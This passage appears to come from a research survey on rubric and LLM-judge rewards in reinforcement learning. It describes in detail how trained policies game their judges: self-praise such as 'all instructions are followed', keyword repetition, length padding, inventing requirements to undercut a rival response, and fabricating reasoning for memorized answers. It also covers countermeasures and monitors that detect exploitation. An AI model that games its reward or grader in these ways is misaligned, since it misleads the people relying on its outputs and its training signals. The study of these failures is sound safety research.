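They planted a bias toward each of four features: particular words, blessings and other warm phrases, self-praise, and a fixed format. They tested each bias on health questions from HealthBench and general instructions from the VerInstruct dataset. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO. They defined the start of exploitation as the step when the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

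| Planted bias | Task | Exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm phrases | Health | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Health | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| Warm phrases | Instructions | Not observed | – |
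| Fixed format | Health | Not observed | – |

The odds ratio compares a feature's odds of appearing in responses that did the task well with its odds in those that didn't. It uses data from the first 60 steps, before exploitation began in any run. When the ratio is near 1, the feature is about equally common in both groups, so ordinary learning doesn't discourage it. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good responses as in the others, so rewarding good responses initially discouraged it, and the policy took much longer to find the bonus.

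Within each task, exploitation always started later when the odds ratio was lower. This pattern comes from six runs and doesn't account for how often a feature appears. The researchers suspect that the policy didn't exploit the biases in two settings because those features were rare, and that it might have done so in a longer run.

After exploitation began, the feature's prevalence usually rose by at least 40 percentage points in 100 steps, though the fixed format spread more slowly. When asked to use each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Changing the size of the bonus did not change the order in which policies discovered the features.

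Self-praise did the most harm, and it was the slowest to appear, so a training run of 400 steps would have looked safe. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8%, a policy trained without any planted bias scored 47.4%, and the policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1%. On a test of instruction following, the corresponding scores were 31.7%, 33.3% and 23.7%. But the self-praising policy trained on instructions scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the original model's 10.3, so that benchmark would not have revealed the harm.

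The exact steps don't carry over to ordinary training. The planted bonus is large, equal to the clean score used as the cutoff between good and bad responses in the odds ratio. The second judge is also meant to add it every time the feature appears. A real judge's bias toward self-praise is probably weaker and less consistent.

The same researchers built an agent that searches training logs for exploitation. The agent is given the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate clean scores. Its best version located the start of exploitation to within 16 steps in five of the six runs where exploitation occurred. In the format run, its estimate was 82 steps late, but still within the range of starting points that different thresholds gave. Simpler monitors that checked 16 fixed checkpoints missed three of the six. The comparison includes only runs with exploitation, so it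 doesn't measure false alarms.

### Self-praise in ordinary training

Two teams had already seen self-praise emerge in 2025 without deliberately introducing it. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used more than 10,000 rubrics to train a 30-billion-parameter model, which quickly learned to exploit particular criteria in the first stages. The team looked for recurring tricks in responses with unusually high rewards and added a check for two of them: opening with praise for the user's question, and praising the response itself. Any response that fails the check gets zero, however well it does on the other criteria.

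A veto is stronger than a negative criterion because a policy can offset a negative criterion's penalty by gaining credit elsewhere. The team reports that the check prevented sudden jumps in reward and let training continue for longer, but gives no numbers for this and no matching run without the check.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li et al., 2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, with a reward of 1 if the judge marked every criterion as met and 0 otherwise. The policy learned to insert remarks such as "all instructions are followed". In response, the researchers trained the judge on human experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with experts from 0.515 to 0.728 F1, about the same as o3-mini's. They also added two criteria to every rubric, so that a response earned 0 if the judge found that it contained odd additions, such as long self-evaluations, or broke off in the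 middle of a sentence.

He et al. say that the added criteria fully solved the problem, but their evidence is a qualitative comparison. In one example, a teacher asks for jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. With the criteria, the policy gives only five jokes, whereas without them it follows each joke with a note on which requirements the joke meets, then repeats the whole set until the text breaks off.

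In another example, the policy must write an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party using only five exclamation points. The policy trained with the original judge adds a count of its exclamation points and a series of rewritten drafts. Training with the improved judge removes these additions, but the invitation contains ten exclamation points. Over the whole benchmark, the policy trained with both countermeasures met every criterion on 58.1% of prompts, up from 51.4% before training. He and colleagues don't report how much each countermeasure contributed to that gain.

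Self-praise still appeared in late 2026. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that its judge could give high scores to responses that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. The researchers used a keyword search to flag such responses, then regraded them with instructions not to reward a claim alone. For their final evaluations, they also required the judge to quote the lines that met each content criterion. This should also help keep the judge from crediting content it only inferred, since it can't quote a statement the response never makes.

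One trained policy generated eight responses per prompt, and in 41.2% of these groups all eight received full rubric credit. The rubric no longer provided a training signal for those groups, so any other term in the reward, such as a length penalty, determined which responses training reinforced.

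## Rubrics written per prompt, fixed rubrics and rubrics that change during training

How easily a policy can exploit a rubric depends partly on where the criteria come from. Developers can apply one fixed rubric to every prompt, write a separate rubric for each prompt, or change the criteria while the policy trains.

Suppose that after some training, the policy's answer to the warfarin question now warns about bleeding, suggests calling the pharmacist and says when to see a doctor, but still recommends ibuprofen in the meantime. The table compares this later answer with the original one. The scores are illustrative and assume that the judge makes no mistakes.

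| Rubric | Criteria and weights | Original answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Uses clear language (1), is well organized (1), contains no wrong advice (1) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Prompt-specific | Warns about serious bleeding (5), suggests a safer painkiller or a call to the pharmacist (3), says when to see a doctor (2) | 2/10 | 10/10 |
| Changing | The same three, plus one added during training: advises against ibuprofen unless a doctor approves it (5) | 2/15 | 10/15 |

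The fixed rubric gives both answers the same score. The prompt-specific rubric rewards the improvement, but after that the policy earns no more reward for dropping the bad advice. Adding a criterion for the bad advice during training rewards that further improvement.

A policy can also satisfy a fixed rubric by doing the same thing in every answer. *Rubric Dropout* gives the example of opening with a tidy bulleted summary, which earns credit for organization whatever the prompt. Prompt-specific rubrics should prevent this, but many of them repeat the same generic criteria, and others are badly written. One medical rubric in the *Rubric Dropout* training data, about the age at which children get a common elbow injury, requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and two technical terms for the injury, each used at least twice, so a policy can earn credit by repeating keywords.

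### Direct comparisons of fixed and prompt-specific rubrics

Prompt-specific rubrics usually do better in direct comparisons, but the margin is small and depends on the test. *ARES* (2026) reports an average benchmark score of 52.7 with prompt-specific rubrics, 51.8 with a fixed list of qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and 49.5 with a judge that had no rubric. The fixed list alone produced about 70% of the gain over no rubric, and it beat the prompt-specific rubrics on HealthBench and WritingBench. In medicine and science, however, Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list did worse than prompt-specific rubrics.

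In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to search the web and write long reports with citations. In one experiment, they trained it for 500 steps on questions about scientific literature, using three kinds of rubric that stayed the same throughout. The table separates the test most like the training questions from the other three.

| Rubric | Scientific literature test | Average of three other tests |
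|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 73.4 | 48.5 |
| One general rubric | 80.6 | 46.2 |
| Prompt-specific, written from memory | 83.2 | 46.3 |
| Prompt-specific, written after a web search | 82.8 | 48.0 |

Training with each of the three rubrics raised the score on the literature test and lowered the average score on the other tests. Outside the training topic, prompt-specific rubrics that a model wrote from memory were hardly better than the general rubric. Giving the rubric writer search results helped more.

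A poor prompt-specific rubric may be worse than none. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on general instructions. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 46.4% with rubrics written by people, 39.5% with rubrics written by o3-mini, and 42.2% with a judge that had no rubric. The judge without a rubric was o3-mini, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics, so the judges' abilities may explain some of the difference between training with and without a rubric. Adding a few fixed requirements to the human-written rubrics lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 44.4% but raised the Arena-Hard score from 52.4% to 53.8%.

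None of these comparisons shows which kind of rubric stays reliable longer after quality peaks. Prompt-specific rubrics don't prevent the decline in quality. Liu and colleagues gave an answer-only judge a rubric for every prompt, and policies still exploited the judge.

### Adding criteria while the policy trains

Rezaei and colleagues look for missing criteria at every training step. For each prompt, they compare eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the initial policy or the previous version of the current one. o3-mini reads the responses in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, they add about eight new criteria to the human-written rubric and score the responses with the longer list.

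They justify this with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can distort training. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric omits those with weights $w_I$. If $g_U$ is the policy update that the true reward would produce and $g_R$ the one that the rubric produces, then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\sum |w_I|,$$

where the square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters $\theta$. Each missing criterion that o3-mini finds makes the bound smaller. This holds only if the judge grades correctly and the new criteria really belong to the true reward.

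An example in the paper shows how the second condition can fail. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards saying that limewater turns milky. One response adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues treat as a desirable detail that the rubric omits. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on this detail would reward a false claim.

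The next table gives win rates in percent. The length-adjusted column estimates the win rate if responses were equally long.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, initial policy as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
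| Plus criteria from pairs, previous policy as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Comparing pairs of responses worked better than reading one response at a time. The best AlpacaEval gain over the starting policy was 25 points before adjusting for length, but only about two after. So the new criteria helped, but most of the policy's advantage still came from longer answers.

Shao and colleagues also discard some of the criteria they add during training. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from search results, which stays in use throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's new responses and writes positive criteria for useful information and negative ones for unwanted behavior. For example, a negative criterion can penalize copying retrieved passages word for word, which can raise a policy's citation score. The researchers then drop any added criterion on which all responses scored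 the same, and keep a limited number of those whose scores vary most.

Over 2,500 steps, this policy scored up to two points higher than one trained only on the initial search-based rubrics, and the gap widened with time. The length of the run makes this useful evidence, but benchmark averages don't show how much either policy exploited its judge. The rule for discarding criteria could also allow copying to return. Once the policy stops copying passages, every response passes the criterion against copying, so the rule removes it. The policy could then copy again until GPT-4.1 detected it.

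### Leaving criteria out at random

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the rubric as written but ignores a random share of a prompt's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. It computes the rewards for all 16 responses to the prompt from the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so dropout requires no extra judging.

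To see what this changes, let $\delta_k$ be the judge's verdict on a response for criterion $k$, minus the group's average verdict. The response's total lead is $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$. If the method drops each criterion with probability $f$, the lead on the remaining criteria, $\tilde{u}$, has

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{u}] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\tilde{u}) = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

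Dividing by the group's standard deviation largely cancels the factor $1-f$, so on average a response keeps its advantage, but the noise depends on how the lead is spread across criteria. Suppose two responses each lead by 5 points, one through a single criterion of weight 10 and the other through ten criteria of weight 1, with $\delta_k = 0.5$ each time. At 50% dropout, the standard deviation of the lead is 2.5 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Exploits that depend on one criterion therefore get a less consistent signal, which may slow their spread, but they are still rewarded on average. The researchers offer this explanation only as intuition.

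The experiments used Qwen3 policies of three sizes, trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, graded responses to HealthBench-Hard (a difficult subset of HealthBench) and ResearchQA (a set of research questions). The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600. The gold score is in percent, and the gap is the training judge's score minus the gold judge's, in percentage points.

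| Policy and test | Gold score, no dropout | 30% | 50% | Gap, no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
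| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 48.1 | 45.2 | 43.9 |

The largest gains were 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. The gap between the judges narrowed in every setting except with the smallest policy on HealthBench-Hard. The researchers recommend dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. When they dropped 60%, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score on HealthBench-Hard fell to 27.7%, below its score without dropout, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what makes a good answer.

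The ResearchQA result is more convincing than the HealthBench-Hard one. Nearly every setting has only one run, but the researchers ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. The 3-point gain comes from the first run, which scored 26.2%. The second scored 23.1%, about the same as without dropout.

Dropout mostly slows the decline in gold score after its peak. The peak scores were similar with and without dropout. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter policy lost 21.5 points after its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The advantage of dropout lasted through two full passes over the training data, so it did more than delay the same collapse by a few steps. A developer who could stop training at the peak would therefore gain much less from dropout.

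Dropout can be less effective when criteria are similar. If three criteria restate one requirement, 50% dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. It raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six settings. The 2.8-point gain comes from the medical policy with two runs and is measured against the weaker run of ordinary dropout.

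The researchers also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria on which responses differ most. The 8-billion-parameter medical policy then scored 27.0%, below the 28.2% it reached with the unchanged rubric. This is a reason for caution about favoring criteria whose scores vary, as Shao and colleagues do in *DR Tulu*, although they also keep adding new criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that omissions from rubrics let policies improve their rubric scores while their answers got worse. Dropout offers little protection against such omissions because it can't add missing criteria.

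### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, search for omissions in the rubric before the policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model writes from the prompt. An attacker model then writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, along with an explanation of what is wrong with it. In the warfarin case, the attacker could submit the later answer, which scores 10 out of 10 while recommending ibuprofen.

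The attack counts only if a verifier gives the answer full marks and a second model confirms that the defect is real and serious. The second model isn't given the rubric, so it judges the answer against the task itself. A repair model then revises the rubric. The new version replaces the old one if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change.

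One example is a question about the capital of France. The original rubric checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the stated location.

The repaired rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects but didn't write a bad answer. Writing the answer helps because other models can then check whether it passes the rubric and fails the task. The average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

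In policy training, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and metric, though the margins were modest. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, the three policies trained with them scored 1.5, 1.3 and 0.3 points above the best alternative. Each run had only about 47 updates, from three passes over about 2,000 prompts in batches of 128. The medical policies in *Rubric Dropout* and in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues peaked after 200 steps or more. The results therefore show that repaired rubrics improve a policy more in a short run, but they don't show whether the rubrics resist exploitation over longer training.

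### Who checks a generated rubric

In RubricArmor, the same language model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If the model lacks the information that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin, it will neither generate an attack based on that interaction nor detect the corresponding defect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested generated rubrics on requests that push a model toward an unsupported conclusion, where an honest answer must admit that the evidence conflicts or is missing. On 45 tasks selected to be difficult, the best rubric generator failed 36% of the time. Rubrics that followed a written list of permitted and prohibited claims never failed. Ordinary prompts probably produce fewer failures, but these results show that a rubric written without reliable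 evidence can reward a confident wrong answer.

Changing a rubric during training adds another risk, because the rubric writer learns what a good answer looks like partly from the policy's own responses. Fan and Yoon (2026) warn in *MetaRubric* that the criteria may drift toward what the policy already does. They therefore revise the wording of criteria but not the underlying requirements. For example, a judge may give credit for "considers the patient's location" when a response only makes a vague remark about regional differences, so the revised criterion requires the response to ask for the location. They accept a revision only if it brings verdicts closer to those of a reference panel on held-out responses and a separate review confirms that the meaning hasn't changed.

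Better wording in a rubric helps only if the judge applies the rubric. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit and removed everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. They therefore also have the judge score whether the required content is present and supported, and take the lowest of the scores.

### Does a moving target prevent exploitation or hide it?

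Fan and Yoon tested whether the final version of a revised rubric works well when used from the start of training. Their 4-billion-parameter policy scored 8.8 on HealthBench-Hard accuracy before training, 10.6 after training with an unchanged rubric, and 13.0 with their full method, which revises the rubric during training. Training with only the final rubric gave a score of 9.0. The final rubric also did worse than the unchanged one on a test of dental X-ray questions. Each result comes from a single run, but both suggest that the revisions suited the errors the policy was making at the time, rather than simply making the rubric better.

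That supports the idea that a changing rubric can adapt to new behavior in the policy. Changing the rubric also makes training harder to audit, because the final rubric is only the last of several standards that shaped the policy. Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops when the rubric and the policy change together.

Changing the rubric during training also makes scores harder to interpret. A reward of 0.7 at step 100 and 0.7 at step 400 may refer to different criteria, so a flat curve could mean steady improvement against a stricter rubric or no improvement. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a method that pauses policy training and updates the rubric generator when rewards stay saturated. This restores a useful training signal, but saturated rewards can also mean that the policy has found an exploit. If the rubric changes whenever rewards stay saturated,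 developers may lose that warning while the exploit remains.

Developers can avoid this by regularly grading the policy on held-out prompts with a gold judge and criteria that never change, as *Rubric Dropout* did. None of these studies compares added criteria, dropout and repaired rubrics in the same long training run under one gold judge, so it isn't known which delays the decline longest.

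## Scoring one response, comparing two, or comparing with a reference

A judge can grade each response separately, compare a policy's responses with one another, or compare each response with a reference. Policies trained on comparisons usually get better final scores than those trained on separate grades. It is less clear whether comparisons also reduce exploitation, because few studies measured it, and the study that best isolates the effect of the judging format trained an image generator.

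The word "reference" has two meanings here. A reference response is a baseline for the policy to beat, and it may be mediocre. A reference answer is supposed to be correct, and the judge checks the policy's response against it.

### How each format becomes a reward

With separate grades, each response's reward is its own grade, so a group of eight responses needs eight judgments. When the judge compares all pairs, the reward is the response's win rate within the group,

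$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}(y_i \succ y_j),$$

where $G$ is the number of responses and the indicator is 1 if the judge prefers response $y_i$ to $y_j$. GRPO then turns win rates into advantages exactly as it does with grades. Eight responses form 28 pairs. Judging each pair in both orders, to offset any preference for a position, takes 56 judgments.

Comparing every response with the same opponent takes far fewer judgments than comparing every pair. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that picks one of the eight responses at random as a pivot and compares the other seven with it in both orders, which takes 14 judgments. The opponent can also be a stored response from outside the group.

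| Format | Judgments for 8 responses | Judgments for 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate grades | 8 | 64 |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 2,016 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 4,032 |
| Random pivot, both orders | 14 | 126 |
| Stored response, both orders | 16 | 128 |

Each comparison also takes more compute than a grade because the judge reads two responses. Liu and colleagues found that, on the same hardware, training with comparisons of all pairs of responses took roughly six times as long as training with a separate grade for each response.

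### What grades and win rates reward

Grading each response separately takes little compute, and one response can't affect another's grade. But the judge has to use its scale consistently, and grades tend to bunch together. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large open-weight model, reports that separate scoring compressed the scores within each group into about a quarter of the reward range. GRPO then magnifies the small differences that remain.

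In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame this magnification for exploitation in image generation. Their policy's rewards kept rising while its images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. They propose win rates as a remedy, partly because they spread the rewards between 0 and 1.

The wider spread can't help by itself, because GRPO divides it out. But win rates do limit the effect of an outlier. Suppose seven responses get almost identical grades, and the eighth gets a much higher one because it contains self-praise. With separate grades, its advantage is about 2.65. If the judge instead ranks all eight consistently, the top response gets 1.53, however strongly the judge prefers it. The policy still learns the exploit, but each update reinforces it less.

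Wang and colleagues tested the format separately from the judge by converting the same reward model's scores into win rates. The drift toward dark images became much weaker, so ranking helped even though the model never saw two images together. *GOPO* (2026) does something similar for language models by using only the ranks of the rewards. Its policies reached higher rewards than those trained with GRPO and improved earlier on benchmarks, but a higher reward isn't evidence that a policy exploits its reward model less.

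Comparisons may also be more accurate. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) finds that, in simulated control tasks, language-model judges were 7 to 10 points more accurate when comparing two outcomes than when scoring them separately. But the judge was near chance when comparing two failures of similar quality, a common situation early in training.

Win rates ignore how much better one response is than another. In Yu's example, one action always earns 0, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. The second wins 90% of comparisons but earns −1.1 on average. Medical advice that is usually a little more helpful but occasionally dangerous could win in the same way. Going back to separate grades may not help under GRPO, because when Yu trained with GRPO on the actual rewards, the policy also chose the worse action in all 20 runs.

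Developers also can't tell from win rates within a group whether the policy is improving or collapsing, because the average is always 50%. They need a fixed opponent or a separate evaluation to see progress.

A pairwise judge reads both responses in one prompt, so a response can also gain by making the other look worse. An answer about ibuprofen could add that "any answer without knee stretches is incomplete", and the judge might then mark down a response that warns about bleeding but lists no stretches. The pairwise policy in Liu and colleagues' experiments used this tactic when it invented extra requirements. Comparing responses does not always prevent ordinary exploitation either, since policies in those experiments also exploited the answer-only pairwise judge.

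Comparisons can also form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If every pair is compared, all three responses get the same win rate. If one response is the pivot and the other two are compared only with it, one wins and the other loses, so the result depends on which response the algorithm picked as the pivot.

### When the order changes the verdict

Judges trained on both orders, like J1, still reversed many of their verdicts when the responses were swapped. The direction of the bias also varies between judges. While preparing the judge for Writing-Zero, Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the higher score to the first response about 60% of the time. Their own judge initially favored the second response, even though it had learned only from pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders. After reinforcement learning on balanced data, it chose the first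 response close to 50% of the time on average, but the rate varied between batches until the researchers adjusted the training weights.

Order can distort the rewards if a judge prefers the response shown first 60% of the time regardless of quality. If the judge compares each pair of eight equally good responses once, always showing them in the order the policy wrote them, the first response has an expected win rate of 60% and the last 40%.

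Yu proves that this kind of bias makes policy updates noisier but doesn't change the expected update, provided the order doesn't depend on what the policy did. In the control tasks, position errors barely affected training even when 25% of the labels were wrong, while random errors at the same rate made it collapse. But the proof doesn't cover a trick that works in only one position, such as an instruction to disregard everything that follows. It also doesn't cover a judge's preference for a certain kind of content, which policies usually exploit.

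Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results offsets position bias but doubles the number of judge calls. Reflection AI compares every response to a prompt with the same opponent, so it can avoid the extra calls by keeping the order the same. If the judge adds 0.1 to the reward of whichever response comes second, and the opponent always comes first, all eight responses gain 0.1, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean.

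### Beating a stored response

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, compared a scalar reward model with an answer-only judge that estimates the probability that a response $y$ beats a stored response $y^*$. The judge considers both orders, and the reward is

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p(\text{yes} \mid y \succ y^*) + p(\text{no} \mid y^* \succ y)\,\right].$$

The first term is the probability that the judge rates $y$ as better, and the second is the probability that it does not rate $y^*$ as better. A copy of $y^*$ therefore scores exactly 0.5.

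The researchers chose $y^*$ by sampling several responses from the starting policy and keeping the one that a scalar reward model scored highest. They call it the ground truth, but it isn't a verified answer.

Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Its overall score on internal tests was 52.3 with the pairwise judge and 50.9 with the scalar model. With the pairwise judge, the policy did better on GPQA (55.1 compared with 52.1) and worse on a coding test (45.9 compared with 47.4). Xu and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning mainly to less reward hacking, but they inferred this from the final scores and didn't measure exploitation. The reward models also weren't matched. The pairwise judge was more accurate on familiar data (69.5% compared with 65.8%), and it used more computation because it read two responses in both orders.

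They expect less exploitation because the win probability levels off. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-point lead already gives an 88% chance of winning, and two more points add only 10 percentage points. A policy that already beats $y^*$ comfortably therefore gains little from raising its score further.

This argument is weaker with GRPO, which would magnify even the difference between win probabilities of 97% and 99%. Reflection AI reports that raw preference scores saturated when it tried them as a reward, and that its first training recipe collapsed when the policy exploited the reward model. Its GRPO judge compares each response with an opponent on nine attributes, using a five-level scale.

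The choice of opponent matters too. In a smaller experiment by Xu and colleagues, the policy's overall score was 39.2 when $y^*$ was a single random sample, 41.7 when it was the best of 30, and 41.2 when it was the best of 50. They attribute the decline to the scalar model's errors, since choosing among more candidates increasingly favors responses that the model overrates, which is itself a form of overoptimization.

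### The same judge in four formats

Aggarwal and colleagues provide the best-matched comparison of formats for text. The judge was Qwen3-1.7B with no further training, and the policy started from the same model. Each policy trained on 1,000 WildChat prompts with eight responses per prompt. When comparing responses, the judge scored each one from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average score, not the win rate. The table shows the policies' win rates in percent.

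| Format | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 39.2 | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Separate grades | 46.2 | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Random pivot | 42.8 | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 49.2 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All groups of three | 48.1 | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Comparing all pairs of responses beat grading each response separately on every measure, though the difference in creative writing is within the margin of error. The judge and data were the same, but comparing all pairs took at least 28 judgments per prompt instead of eight, so some of the gain may come from averaging more judgments. Comparing with the pivot took about twice as many judgments as separate grading and did only slightly better on three of the four measures.

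The researchers report final win rates and didn't measure exploitation, but the length adjustment gives a hint of it. Adjusting for length lowered the win rate by 6.1 points with separate grades, 5.3 with all pairs and 1.8 with the pivot. Comparing all pairs doesn't seem to have prevented padding, while the pivot may have reduced it.

In the same experiment, a policy trained with Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored 43.0% on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, 6.0% on hard prompts and 8.4% on creative writing. The policy trained with the small judge beat it only on creative writing when the judge graded responses separately, but on all three when the judge compared all pairs. Much of the judge's advantage therefore came from the format, and the researchers didn't try converting the scalar model's scores to ranks.

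### Measured exploitation in writing and exam questions

Writing-Zero measured exploitation directly, as the amount of needless explanation and self-praise. The policy trained with the pairwise judge wrote less of this than either the policy trained with a scalar reward model or a model fine-tuned on example responses. It made up about 10% of the fine-tuned model's text.

Jia and colleagues chose a random opponent because the policy soon surpasses a stored one. They dropped prompts with lopsided results because the opponent might be unusually weak or strong, or contain a superficial feature that influences the judge too much. They also tried requiring a response to win two separate judgments, which raised the gold score only from 3.84 to 3.86. The training data and algorithms also differed, so the format may not be the reason padding decreased.

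Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, studied a different exploit, in which a policy memorizes an answer and generates made-up reasoning to justify it. They deliberately induced this behavior by first training the policy mostly on final answers to math or medical exam questions. During reinforcement learning, they gave the same policy the correct answer to each question and had it write eight responses as examples of reasoning backward from a known answer. A small judge compared each correct response with all eight examples in both orders, and the response earned a bonus if its win rate exceeded 50%.

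The next table gives average accuracy in percent for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The math column covers five tests and the medical column six.

| Reward | Trained on math | Trained on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key only | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| With separate grades | 52.8 | 47.8 |
| With all pairs | 53.4 | 49.9 |
| With pairs, judge sees a worked solution | 52.5 | 52.4 |
| With comparison to the eight prompted responses | 55.5 | 55.4 |

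Adding grades or ordinary comparisons to the answer key made the policy less accurate than using the answer key alone. Only comparisons with specially prompted opponents helped. Lin and colleagues found that these comparisons separated good reasoning from bad more clearly than ordinary ones did, and produced fewer cycles.

They also measured the exploit by having Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the policy's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. On medical questions, the reasoning got worse after training with the answer key alone and better after training with their method. This shows less exploitation of the answer key, but they didn't test whether the policy learned to exploit the small judge. All methods used the same training data but very different amounts of computation. Their method needs 128 judgments for a question if all eight responses are correct. It also needs an answer key,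 so it can't be applied directly to essays.

### Checking against a reference answer

A reference answer gives the judge facts it might lack. In the warfarin case, a judge with a reference that includes the risk of serious bleeding can check whether the response warns about it. The judge may still give credit for a superficial match, such as a remark about bleeding gums, or reject a correct warning because it is worded differently. The verifiers that accepted master keys did so even though they had reference answers.

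Aggarwal and colleagues tested the value of a reference answer on 3,000 math problems whose answers a simple program can't check reliably. They trained one 32-billion-parameter judge to grade with the reference and another to grade without it. The judge with the reference was 92% accurate, about 10 points higher than the other. But the policies trained with the two judges did about equally well on five math competitions, averaging 43.2% with the reference and 43.4% without it. The reference helped more when the judge was a 1.7-billion-parameter model with no special training, raising the policy's average from 38.8% to 40.7%.

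A reference is useful only if the judge recognizes a correct answer written in a different form. In another experiment, the same researchers trained policies on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and other complex expressions. Average accuracy started at 13.3% and rose to 31.8% when GPT-OSS-120B checked answers against the references, but fell to 9.5% when General-Verifier did. On problems with mostly simple answers, the two verifiers produced policies with nearly equal accuracy, 30.5% and 29.9%. General-Verifier missed many correct answers in a separate test, which may explain the drop. The policy could also have exploited General-Verifier, and the final accuracy isn't enough to tell which happened.

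## Training in which a model judges its own outputs

Most of the judges so far have been separate models, but a policy can also judge itself. It writes several responses to a prompt, grades each one, and learns from the grades. Wu (2025) calls this self-rewarding in *Sailing by the Stars*.

A live judge uses the policy's current parameters, so any update that changes how the model writes can also change how it grades. A frozen judge is a copy saved before training, so its standards stay the same while the policy changes. Aggarwal and colleagues used a small frozen judge of this kind to compare judging formats.

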